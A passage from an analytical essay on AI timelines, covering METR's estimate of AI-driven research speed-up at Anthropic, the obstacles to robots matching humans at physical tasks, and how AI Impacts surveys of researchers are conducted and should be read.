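METR's report surprised many people who follow the subject, including some at METR. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in an acceleration they had initially thought unlikely. Within a week, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their forecast of a SAR to 2027. thezvi made only a minor change, pointing out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and arguing that anyone who now made a large revision had ignored earlier evidence. That argument is partly fair, but the earlier figure came from the company itself, and an outside group with access to the data gave people a better reason to believe it.

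Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous abilities. To cross it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic had written in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

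METR's numbers leave more doubt than Cotra's conclusion suggests. Its estimate of 1.9 compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company had earlier sustained a rate 20% faster than that, recent progress would be about 1.6 times its fastest sustained rate. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could cross the threshold before any benchmark shows a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

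McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including its position against the policy. Repeating METR's measurement in mid-2027, on models that don't exist yet, would be a more useful test for forecasters. If Anthropic's pace is still about twice the old rate then, the speed-up was probably a single large step, and forecasts that rely on compounding will need later dates.

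## Physical tasks and why their date comes later

The research that METR studied at Anthropic happens almost entirely on computers, where an AI system can test a new idea as soon as chips are free. Testing whether a robot can hang up a shirt requires building the robot and waiting while it tries. Physical trials are slower and more expensive, so most forecasters give physical work a later date, five years later in the two-part claim.

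Physical work is also too large a part of the economy to leave out. On a 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, the researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman estimated that about 30% of American working time goes to tasks people could do entirely remotely. AI could beat every expert at those tasks and still not do most of the work people are paid for. Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, made the same distinction in *My last three years of work* (2024). She expected AI to do essentially everything a remote worker can do, and do it better, but thought electricians, plumbers and hair stylists could expect to keep working for much longer than five years.

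### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of data

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests like an adult, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this difference, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

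Moravec's paradox suggests that computers will master physical tasks after intellectual ones, but not how much later. It also no longer fully holds. In 1988 Moravec counted recognizing objects in pictures among the tasks that are hard for computers. They now do it well because researchers found a way for them to learn it from very large numbers of examples. The argument now is therefore mostly about whether that many examples exist for physical skills.

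Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots have to learn from video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the internet contains almost no such data. Companies collect it by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task such as folding a towel. In August 2025, the largest dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he calculated, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

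But companies can collect data faster than that. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take about 1,700 years. If the pace doubled every year, it would take until about 2036, and if it tripled, until 2033. The largest technology companies could afford this. At $20 an hour, the full 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion in wages, or 2.4% of what the four largest planned to invest in 2026.

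Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do. They may need less, because they can start from a model that can already recognize objects and interpret instructions. But if the recordings are too similar, robots may need more, since a million hours of folding towels teaches a robot little about plumbing.

Goldberg considers two sources of data that are easier to obtain and finds problems with both. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but software can't recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects because friction and small deformations are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

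He puts more hope in robots that are already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. Revenue from such robots funds the data collection, and a company can gradually extend them to similar tasks. Adding one task at a time is probably too slow to cover all physical work by 2035, but that won't be necessary if skills start to transfer between tasks as they did in language models.

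### Touch, hands and breakages

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data, so more of it won't help. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetized, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and video records none of what they detect.

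Brooks also argues more broadly that machine learning's successes with speech, images and text all depended on ways of preparing the raw signal that engineers had already developed. Speech recognition, for example, drew on decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a voice a listener needs. He says nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so a learning system has nothing suitable to start from.

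The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. Touch made the woman much faster, but she still lit the match without it, and she had had no time to practise. A robot could also make up for poor touch with cameras in its wrists or sensors that human hands lack. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), point out that surgical robots under human control can be gentler and more precise than human hands, and that one can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane, though their source for the egg is the manufacturer's advertising. If a person can do delicate work through a robot, then the robot lacks only the control, at least for that kind of work.

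Robots also lack suitable hardware for general work. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks reports that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Demonstrations by teleoperation have similar limits. Benjie Holson, a roboticist and colleague whom Brooks quotes, estimates that they are precise to one to three centimetres, which is good enough for handling towels but far too coarse for repairing watches.

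Mistakes are also harder to undo in the physical world. A coding agent that fails can restore the files and try again, but a robot can't restore a plate it has dropped and broken. If cooking a meal takes 100 actions and any failure ruins the meal, a robot that succeeds at 99% of its actions finishes 37% of its meals. To finish 90%, it needs a success rate of 99.9% on each action. A robot that can notice and correct its mistakes can manage with a lower rate.

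Physical tasks also take longer to practice. A million attempts at a 30-second task would occupy one robot for almost a year, even if it never stopped and nobody had to tidy up between attempts. A thousand robots could make them in a little over eight hours. Buying more robots can therefore recover most of the lost time, which is one reason to expect robotics to speed up if investors believe it will soon be profitable.

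### How a robot model turns words into movement

Most of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from internet data what a cup looks like and what "put the cup in the sink" means. They then train it further on robot recordings to output movements instead of text when given an instruction and a camera image.

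Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, generates a robot arm's movements the way a chatbot generates text. It divides each dimension of the arm's motion into 256 steps and predicts a number for each dimension as if it were the next word. Many newer models have an additional component that produces about a second of smooth motion at a time. The robot carries out the motion, takes new pictures and runs the model again, repeating this many times during a task.

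This design gives robots general knowledge that no teleoperator has to demonstrate. A robot can pick up a toy dinosaur that never appeared in its recordings, because its model was trained on internet data that includes dinosaurs. But the internet contains no information about how hard to squeeze the toy. Brooks also objects that such systems learn to react to what their sensors detect at each moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Some newer models partly address this objection by generating a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the plate", before they select a movement.

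### Robot results of 2025 and 2026

Independent tests of household robots are still rare. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by a group at Stanford University, teams submitted programs for 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The organizers supplied 10,000 demonstrations and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. The winning program scored 26%. A person would score close to 100% on chores like these, so the gap between programs and people is far wider than on most tests of digital work. Physical contact is hard to simulate accurately, so the same program may perform differently in a real kitchen.

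Companies report better results, but on tasks they chose themselves. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, tested its model π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms, although its training data included only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 homes. The rest of the data came from other robots and the internet. This is the best sign so far that household skills can carry over to unfamiliar rooms. The company also said the robot often made mistakes.

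Holson has proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Within months, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could do several of them, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, with a success rate of about half after training on a few hours of demonstrations for each task. This was quick progress on tasks chosen to show what robots couldn't do, but the robots needed hours of demonstrations that a child wouldn't need, and they still failed too often for household use.

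Factory and warehouse robots are much more reliable because their tasks hardly vary. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or one part every 50 seconds. Goldberg's figures for Ambi imply about seven seconds per parcel, or roughly 520 an hour, and he says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, which would mean they fail less than 1% of the time. Ambi's machines are built for parcels, though, and can't handle shirts.

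In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks writes that by the middle of that year nobody had shown a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered American home, and that the "homes" in company videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. He also had not seen a robot repeatedly help an elderly person out of bed or carry a parcel from a van through a front door. His standard, a robot that works repeatedly in almost any home, is much stricter than success in three homes and closer to what the 2035 claim requires.

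Brooks and Goldberg have money at stake as well as expertise. Brooks's current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, and Goldberg's company sells the kind of specialized machine he recommends. The optimists have at least as much at stake. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect humanoids to do surgery, factory work and household service within a few years. Musk's company Tesla is developing a humanoid, and Nvidia sells the chips that robots use.

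### Driverless cars

Driving is the physical skill for which AI has the longest public record. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo cars in 2012. By August 2026, 39 years after the talk and 14 years after that ride, Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, a small fraction of the city's traffic.

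Waymo's cars are now safer than ordinary drivers by the company's own measurements. In a 2025 scientific journal paper, Waymo staff reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. The researchers compared the cars with average drivers, who include the drunk and the tired. Surpassing the best drivers is harder, and good drivers have so few serious crashes that it would take far more miles to show that the cars are safer than them.

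The cars also still depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, according to a company statement that Brooks quotes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. But some stopped and sent requests for confirmation to remote workers, and so many requests came at once that waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks concludes that the company has not yet delivered the driverless car that people expected. He is right to count small jobs like closing a door when the claim is about *every* physical task.

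In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across several fields and found, using data on Tesla's driver-assistance system, that the horizon for driving doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in five years, whereas doubling every four months would multiply it by about 33,000. The figure covers only Tesla's system, and Waymo's is much better, so it may be a poor guide to how fast driving could have improved. It is also unclear what a time horizon means for driving, since a long trip is mostly the same short task repeated. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that physical skills will improve at the pace of software.

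Judging by the history of self-driving cars may put the date for other physical tasks too early or too late. Driving is easier than most manual work because a car mainly has to avoid touching anything, but its mistakes can kill people, so companies spent years on rare events before they removed the driver. A robot that folds laundry can start work with a much higher error rate. For most of those 39 years, engineers also lacked today's learning methods and computing power.

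### Robotics at its present pace

One way to assess the 2035 half of the claim is to assume that robotics will continue roughly as it has, with people doing most of the research. Brooks's forecasts are the most specific of those that assume this. He expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. He also predicts that robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If he is right, the all-tasks claim fails for 2035 unless some laboratory has a far better robot that can't yet be deployed, and he thinks laboratories aren't close either.

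Most of his dates are lower limits, which are easier to get right than forecasts for a particular year. He bases them on how long research has taken during his five decades in robotics. He admits that this experience did not prepare him for language models. In 2018 he predicted that a big new idea would take over AI in 2023 at the earliest, but he did not know what it would be. A similar surprise in robotics would make his dates too late.

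Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but gives no date, and his argument is compatible with very different ones. If robot data doubles every year, it will match the amount of text and image data in the mid-2030s, and capable robots might follow soon after. If companies run out of money or patience before robots become useful, data collection could stall for a decade. Neither outcome depends on when digital AI becomes superhuman, so a forecaster who relies on ordinary progress in robotics has no reason to expect a fixed gap between superhuman digital AI and capable robots.

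### Help from superhuman digital AI

The other way starts from the 2030 half of the claim. Once AI surpasses the best experts at every non-robotic task, it also surpasses the best robot designers, control engineers and writers of simulation software. MacAskill and Moorhouse name two main barriers to dexterous robots, control and cost. They treat control as a matter of better algorithms and more computing power, both of which AI would by then be producing very quickly. People would still have to build the first advanced robots, but AI could design them and manage the workers.

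Sevilla and Edelman discuss how AI could direct people's manual work more closely. An untrained worker could hold up a phone, and AI would watch through its camera, show the next movement and point out mistakes. This would let AI do skilled physical work before there are good robots, but it would not meet the 2035 claim because a person would still make the movements. It could also speed up robot production. One of the two thought production might rise by about 50%, since factories would have plenty of skilled workers but would be limited by the machines they already had. The other thought the effect could be much larger.

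They also disagreed about how much AI could speed up research. One expected improvement to come mainly from building a machine, watching people use it and then building a better one, which takes time however clever the designer is. The other replied that AI could run many experiments in parallel, and guessed that running a million at once might make research six or seven times as fast.

Some delays would remain even then. Suppose a robot hand has to survive a million grasps at one every five seconds. Testing it takes 58 days, and building more test rigs doesn't shorten the test of any one hand. But about 30 such tests can be run in a row in five years, and engineers can try many designs in each round. If human teams now need a year for each new version of a hand, AI-led work might fit decades' worth of versions into those five years. The time needed for testing is therefore a reason to doubt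 that the gap could be as short as a few months, but not to doubt that five years would be enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace many physical experiments in robotics. Goldberg objects that the forces between a finger and an object depend on microscopic details of both surfaces, which somebody has to measure. Superhuman AI could write better simulators and work out which measurements matter most, so it would probably need far fewer real trials, but it couldn't obtain the measurements by reasoning alone. The number of trials it would need is perhaps the largest unknown in the length of the gap, and current evidence doesn't settle it.

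The gap between superhuman digital AI and equally capable robots should shrink if digital AI arrives late, because ordinary robotics research will have advanced in the meantime. Suppose that research alone would produce robots that match the best human workers in 2045, and that superhuman digital AI would produce them within five years of its arrival. If digital AI arrives in 2030, the robots follow by 2035. If it arrives in 2042, they follow by 2045 at the latest, since ordinary research would produce them by then anyway. A five-year gap is therefore reasonable for someone who expects superhuman digital AI by 2030, but it doesn't apply to every arrival date.

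### How long a billion robots would take

Forecasts of when robots will *replace* human workers also depend on how fast factories can make them. A billion robots working around the clock would put in more hours than the world's 3.5 billion or so workers.

Factories are a long way from that. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, roughly twice as many as ten years earlier, or growth of about 7% a year. If that growth continued and no robot wore out, it would take about 70 years to make a billion. Most of these machines are fixed arms that could not do a plumber's job. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that companies made perhaps 10,000 humanoids in 2025. The table starts from that guess and also assumes that no robot wears out.

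| Growth in yearly production | Year the total passes 100 million | Year the total passes 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 2046 | 2051 |
| Doubling every year | 2038 | 2041 |
| Tripling every year | 2034 | 2036 |
| Tenfold every year | 2029 | 2030 |

Doubling production every year for 16 years would already be extraordinary for a large machine. At that rate, factories would make 655 million robots in 2041, several times the number of cars they make now. SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket by 38% a year over eight years, which Brooks considers very high growth for any complex technology.

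MacAskill and Moorhouse think the number of robots could grow much faster because robots would pay for themselves. In one example, they assume a robot costs $100,000 and works five times the hours of an employee paid $50,000 a year, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it earns back its price in less than six months. If owners spent all the income on more robots, the number would double about twice a year, and 100,000 robots would become a billion in under seven years. In another example, automated factories build more of themselves, doubling in number every two and a half years. At that rate, the same growth would take 33 years. Both examples assume robots that can fully replace workers, so they describe growth after such robots exist and give no date for their arrival.

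These figures depend heavily on price. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to get 20% cheaper each time cumulative production doubles, as solar panels did. Over the 16.6 doublings needed to reach a billion robots a year, the price would fall by 97.5%, from $100,000 to about $2,500. Brooks doubts that machines can get cheaper the way electronics did, because a motor that lifts a heavy box can't shrink like a transistor. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as allowing for "perhaps, just perhaps" a fourfold reduction, which would bring the price down to $25,000. Even that would be low compared with a yearly wage, if the robot worked as well as a person. Some simpler humanoids already cost less, but they can't do the work.

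The 2035 claim is about capability, not deployment, so it requires none of this. Capability depends on production only for data and testing, which require far fewer robots. A fleet of 100,000 robots running day and night would record 100,000 years of experience in one year and, at $100,000 each, would cost $10 billion. Musk, Huang and other optimists could therefore be right about what robots will be able to do by 2035 even if there were still only one robot for every thousand workers.

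### Where the five years come from

Sevilla and Edelman come closest to estimating the length of the gap. Their central dates for AI that can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people are 2034 and 2035. The second date has a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They then allow three years for a robot workforce of hundreds of millions or more. In the sequence they discuss, investors spend $100 billion on a million robots, then $1 trillion on ten million, then $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world economy, on a hundred million, as each round proves profitable.

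They did not derive the three years from a model, and they joke about how little effort went into their dates for cognitive work. Their gap also differs from the one in the two-part claim because it ends with a huge workforce, whereas the 2035 claim requires only the ability. Excluding the time needed to manufacture that workforce would shorten their gap. But they also count fine motor control among the last *cognitive* tasks that AI will master, so their 2034 and 2035 dates already include part of the difficulty of robotics. Excluding that part would make their date for purely digital work earlier and lengthen the gap. The two corrections might leave a gap of about five years, but neither of them has estimated either correction.

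The other models don't derive a five-year gap for capability either. The AI Futures Model covers only cognitive work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how fast robots could multiply, but not how long it would take to make them as skilled as people. Deriving the gap would require estimating how much physical data the hardest tasks need, how quickly robots could collect it, and how many versions of a robot hand engineers would have to build and test. Forecasters have rough figures for the speed of data collection but almost nothing for the other two.

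The five-year gap is therefore a judgement, and a reasonable one if digital AI is as capable by 2030 as the first half of the claim says. But this makes the forecast for robots depend on the forecast for digital AI. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of superhuman digital AI by 2030, and a 50% chance that robots catch up within five years of it, gets a 20% chance of both. Digital AI could also arrive after 2030 and robots catch up in less than five years, which would raise the total chance for 2035. Those cases would have to add another 20 percentage points for the total to reach 40%, but they leave less time to build and test a better robot hand.

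## Surveys of AI researchers

No model gives a date for AI that can do every task, including physical ones, so the main alternative is to ask the people who build AI what they expect. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times since 2016, and most claims about what "AI researchers" expect come from its surveys. Respondents can draw on anything they know, including robotics, but readers can't see how respondents reached their answers. The answers also depend heavily on how AI Impacts words the question.

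### Who answers

AI Impacts sends its survey to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it chose them from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has chosen them from six venues. The table shows when the combined answers give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and of full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

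| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates for the first three surveys. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its dates here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). For the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives 2059 and *Thousands of AI Authors* gives 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, because the paper also describes that forecast as 37 years away, which would make it 2059.

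The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. People with strong views about AI's future may be more likely to answer, which would bias the results. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates, but they could not know what nonrespondents thought about timelines. According to Portfolio, the survey probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Their staff see the strongest models first, so the survey may be missing some of the earliest predicted dates.

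### From three answers to one curve

Half of the respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve showing how the probability rises over time.

AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. In this distribution, the probability of arrival around t years from now is proportional to:

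t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

The analysts choose the shape k and the scale θ that bring the curve closest to the person's answers. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports some very poor fits. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through every point.

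AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging everyone's probability for each year. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 70% and 95%. The average is 36%, although the middle researcher thinks the chance is only 10%. The published 50% year is when this average reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's date. Averaging the years instead would give too much weight to a few enormous answers. In 2023, such answers raised the mean for a 50% chance of full automation of labour to about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

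Adamczewski takes the median of the probabilities, though he has very little confidence that it is better than the mean. He is much more confident that summaries should show how widely researchers disagree. With AI Impacts' method, the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 forecast reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110.

Asking for probabilities rather than years also produces much later forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. One possible reason is that people who have never thought about a date can easily give it a low probability, but people asked when the chance will reach 50% have to name a year. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast from 2022 to 2023, so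 dates from different surveys are comparable only if they used the same question format.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Jobs consist of tasks, so full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI, but researchers in all four surveys put it more than half a century later. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know the cause. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi calls the 2023 survey as a whole "full of contradictions".

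The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations appears in the raw answers, so the statistical analysis did not create it. Among respondents who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the people who answered them probably don't explain the gap.

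Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". This could explain part of the gap between the two forecasts if researchers expect a war or another catastrophe to stop AI research, but it can't explain much. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while full automation of labour has only a 20% chance by 2051. Even if a disruption ruled out automation entirely, researchers would have to consider such a disruption at least 60% likely by the middle of the century to account for that difference.

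The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before respondents forecast full automation of labour, they estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then do the same for an occupation they think would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just answered 2120 for judges can hardly give an earlier year for all occupations. Respondents in the HLMI group don't have to think of the hardest task, so they may be picturing a fairly ordinary one. If so, 2047 is too early as a forecast for every task. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they forecast HLMI.

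Researchers may also understand the two words differently. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, whereas "occupation" may bring to mind a real surgeon, with patients who trust her and a hospital that is liable for her mistakes. Both questions tell respondents to consider only whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, but some may have ignored this. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, the probabilities for full automation of labour form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%, while those for HLMI are much less polarized. Respondents may have interpreted the occupation question in different ways, or they may simply disagree that much.

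Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when HLMI, defined as machines that outperform people at *every* task, would arrive. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly use an older survey's definition, machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a far lower bar than automating every occupation, so a gap of decades between the two forecasts would be reasonable. The gap is harder to explain under the 2023 definition.

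The 2023 survey also produced a third estimate, based on how much of the distance to human-level performance researchers said their own area had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation of labour. This supports the earlier date for the areas that AI researchers work in, but it is weak evidence about the hardest physical tasks, because few researchers work on anything like plumbing.

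The 2023 survey's support for the claim that AI will outperform people at all tasks by 2035 depends heavily on how the question was worded. Linear interpolation between its forecasts of 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047 gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a bit over a 25% chance by 2035, while full automation of labour doesn't reach 10% until 2037. Anyone citing the survey for a date should therefore give both figures, but few do. Of 20 papers citing the survey that Adamczewski checked, seven reported at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the one for HLMI.

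Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers to both questions, and his method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument, but it also makes the forecast worse if one question measures researchers' beliefs about capability and the other mostly measures something else. The direction of change is more reliable than any of the dates, since forecasts for both HLMI and full automation of labour have moved earlier in each survey since 2022.

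Neither question is about AI that surpasses the best experts. On a separate question that comes closer, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance 30 years after. Many researchers evidently expect a long delay between AI matching people and far surpassing them.

### Milestones for mental and physical tasks

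The surveys also cover narrower milestones, which are easier to check. The 2023 survey included 39 tasks, and about 250 researchers estimated when each would become feasible. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Researchers gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033.

The respondents did not expect physical tasks in general to take machines longer than intellectual ones. They expected machines to fold laundry, assemble LEGO from instructions and beat the fastest people in a street race with a two-legged robot in roughly the same period as translation and school essays. The tasks with the latest dates included wiring a house, but also writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Among the occupations, they expected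 machines to replace truck drivers well before AI researchers. The respondents seem to have judged tasks by how hard they are for people, which is a mistake according to Moravec's paradox.

### How the milestones turned out

Enough time has passed to compare the 2016 milestone forecasts with what happened. The years in the table are the median forecasts from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey. Some of the years are approximate.

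| Milestone | 50% year | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Language models could do this for widely spoken languages by 2023 | Slightly early |
| Write simple Python programs from a description and examples | About 2024 | OpenAI's Codex wrote many in 2021, and GPT-4 was far more reliable in 2023 | One to three years early |
| Write a high-school essay that gets a good grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 | About three years early |
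| Do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on a past contest in 2025 | About 25 years early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots can fold clothes, but not at a shop worker's speed and reliability | Late |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks have carried freight on a few routes since 2025 | Probably late |
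| Beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | More than ten years away | AlphaGo won in 2016 after playing far more games | Disputed |

The best-known dispute is over Go. The survey's question was when AI would beat the best players after learning from little practice, which remains a weakness of AI. AlphaGo didn't meet that condition, because it had played many millions of games against itself, while a professional plays perhaps tens of thousands in a lifetime. People still often cite Go as a milestone that researchers thought was more than a decade away and that AlphaGo reached almost immediately.

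The definition of feasibility makes it hard to say that a forecast has failed. For example, a lab might be able to build a Go program that learns from few games but have no reason to spend a year on it. This objection is weaker for laundry, because several robotics companies have worked hard on folding clothes. For driving, the survey asked about everything a truck driver does, including securing loads and dealing with breakdowns, so a few driverless routes don't meet the milestone.

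Later surveys are also hard to grade because AI Impacts kept asking about old tasks whether or not AI could already do them, and the gamma distributions fitted to the answers can only produce dates after the survey. The October 2023 forecasts therefore put simple Python programs and school essays in the future, seven months after the release of GPT-4. This also complicates Grace and colleagues' comparison of 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, in which the forecast dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. Some of those delays are real, as with laundry, but others may appear only because the fitted date can't fall in the past.

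If researchers judge 50% dates well, about half of the milestones should arrive before those dates and half after. Four of these seven tasks were early and two were late, which is compatible with good judgment, but the tasks aren't a random selection. The type of task is more informative, since all four early ones can be done on a computer and both late ones need a machine that moves. In 2016 researchers expected robots to fold laundry about four years before AI could write a good school essay, but the essays came first. The largest error by far was in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. If the same pattern holds for the remaining tasks, the survey dates are too late for most non-robotic work and too early for much physical work.

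The forecasts for HLMI suggest that researchers react to progress more than they anticipate it. Between 2016 and 2022, when language models went from barely coherent to useful, the forecast date moved only one year earlier. Over the next 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved an average of one year earlier over that period, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of particular tasks.

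All three changes in the HLMI date have been towards earlier years. If forecasters use their evidence well, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, so a long run of changes in one direction would mean that they are adjusting too slowly. But three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. A stronger reason to expect an earlier date from the next survey is that the latest answers are from December 2024, before the rapid growth of METR's time horizons in 2025 and early 2026.

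### Older and smaller surveys

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known earlier survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their 170 respondents came from four groups.

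| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All respondents | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These are medians of the individual answers, without fitted curves. The mean year for a 50% chance was later, at 2081, because a few people gave very late dates.

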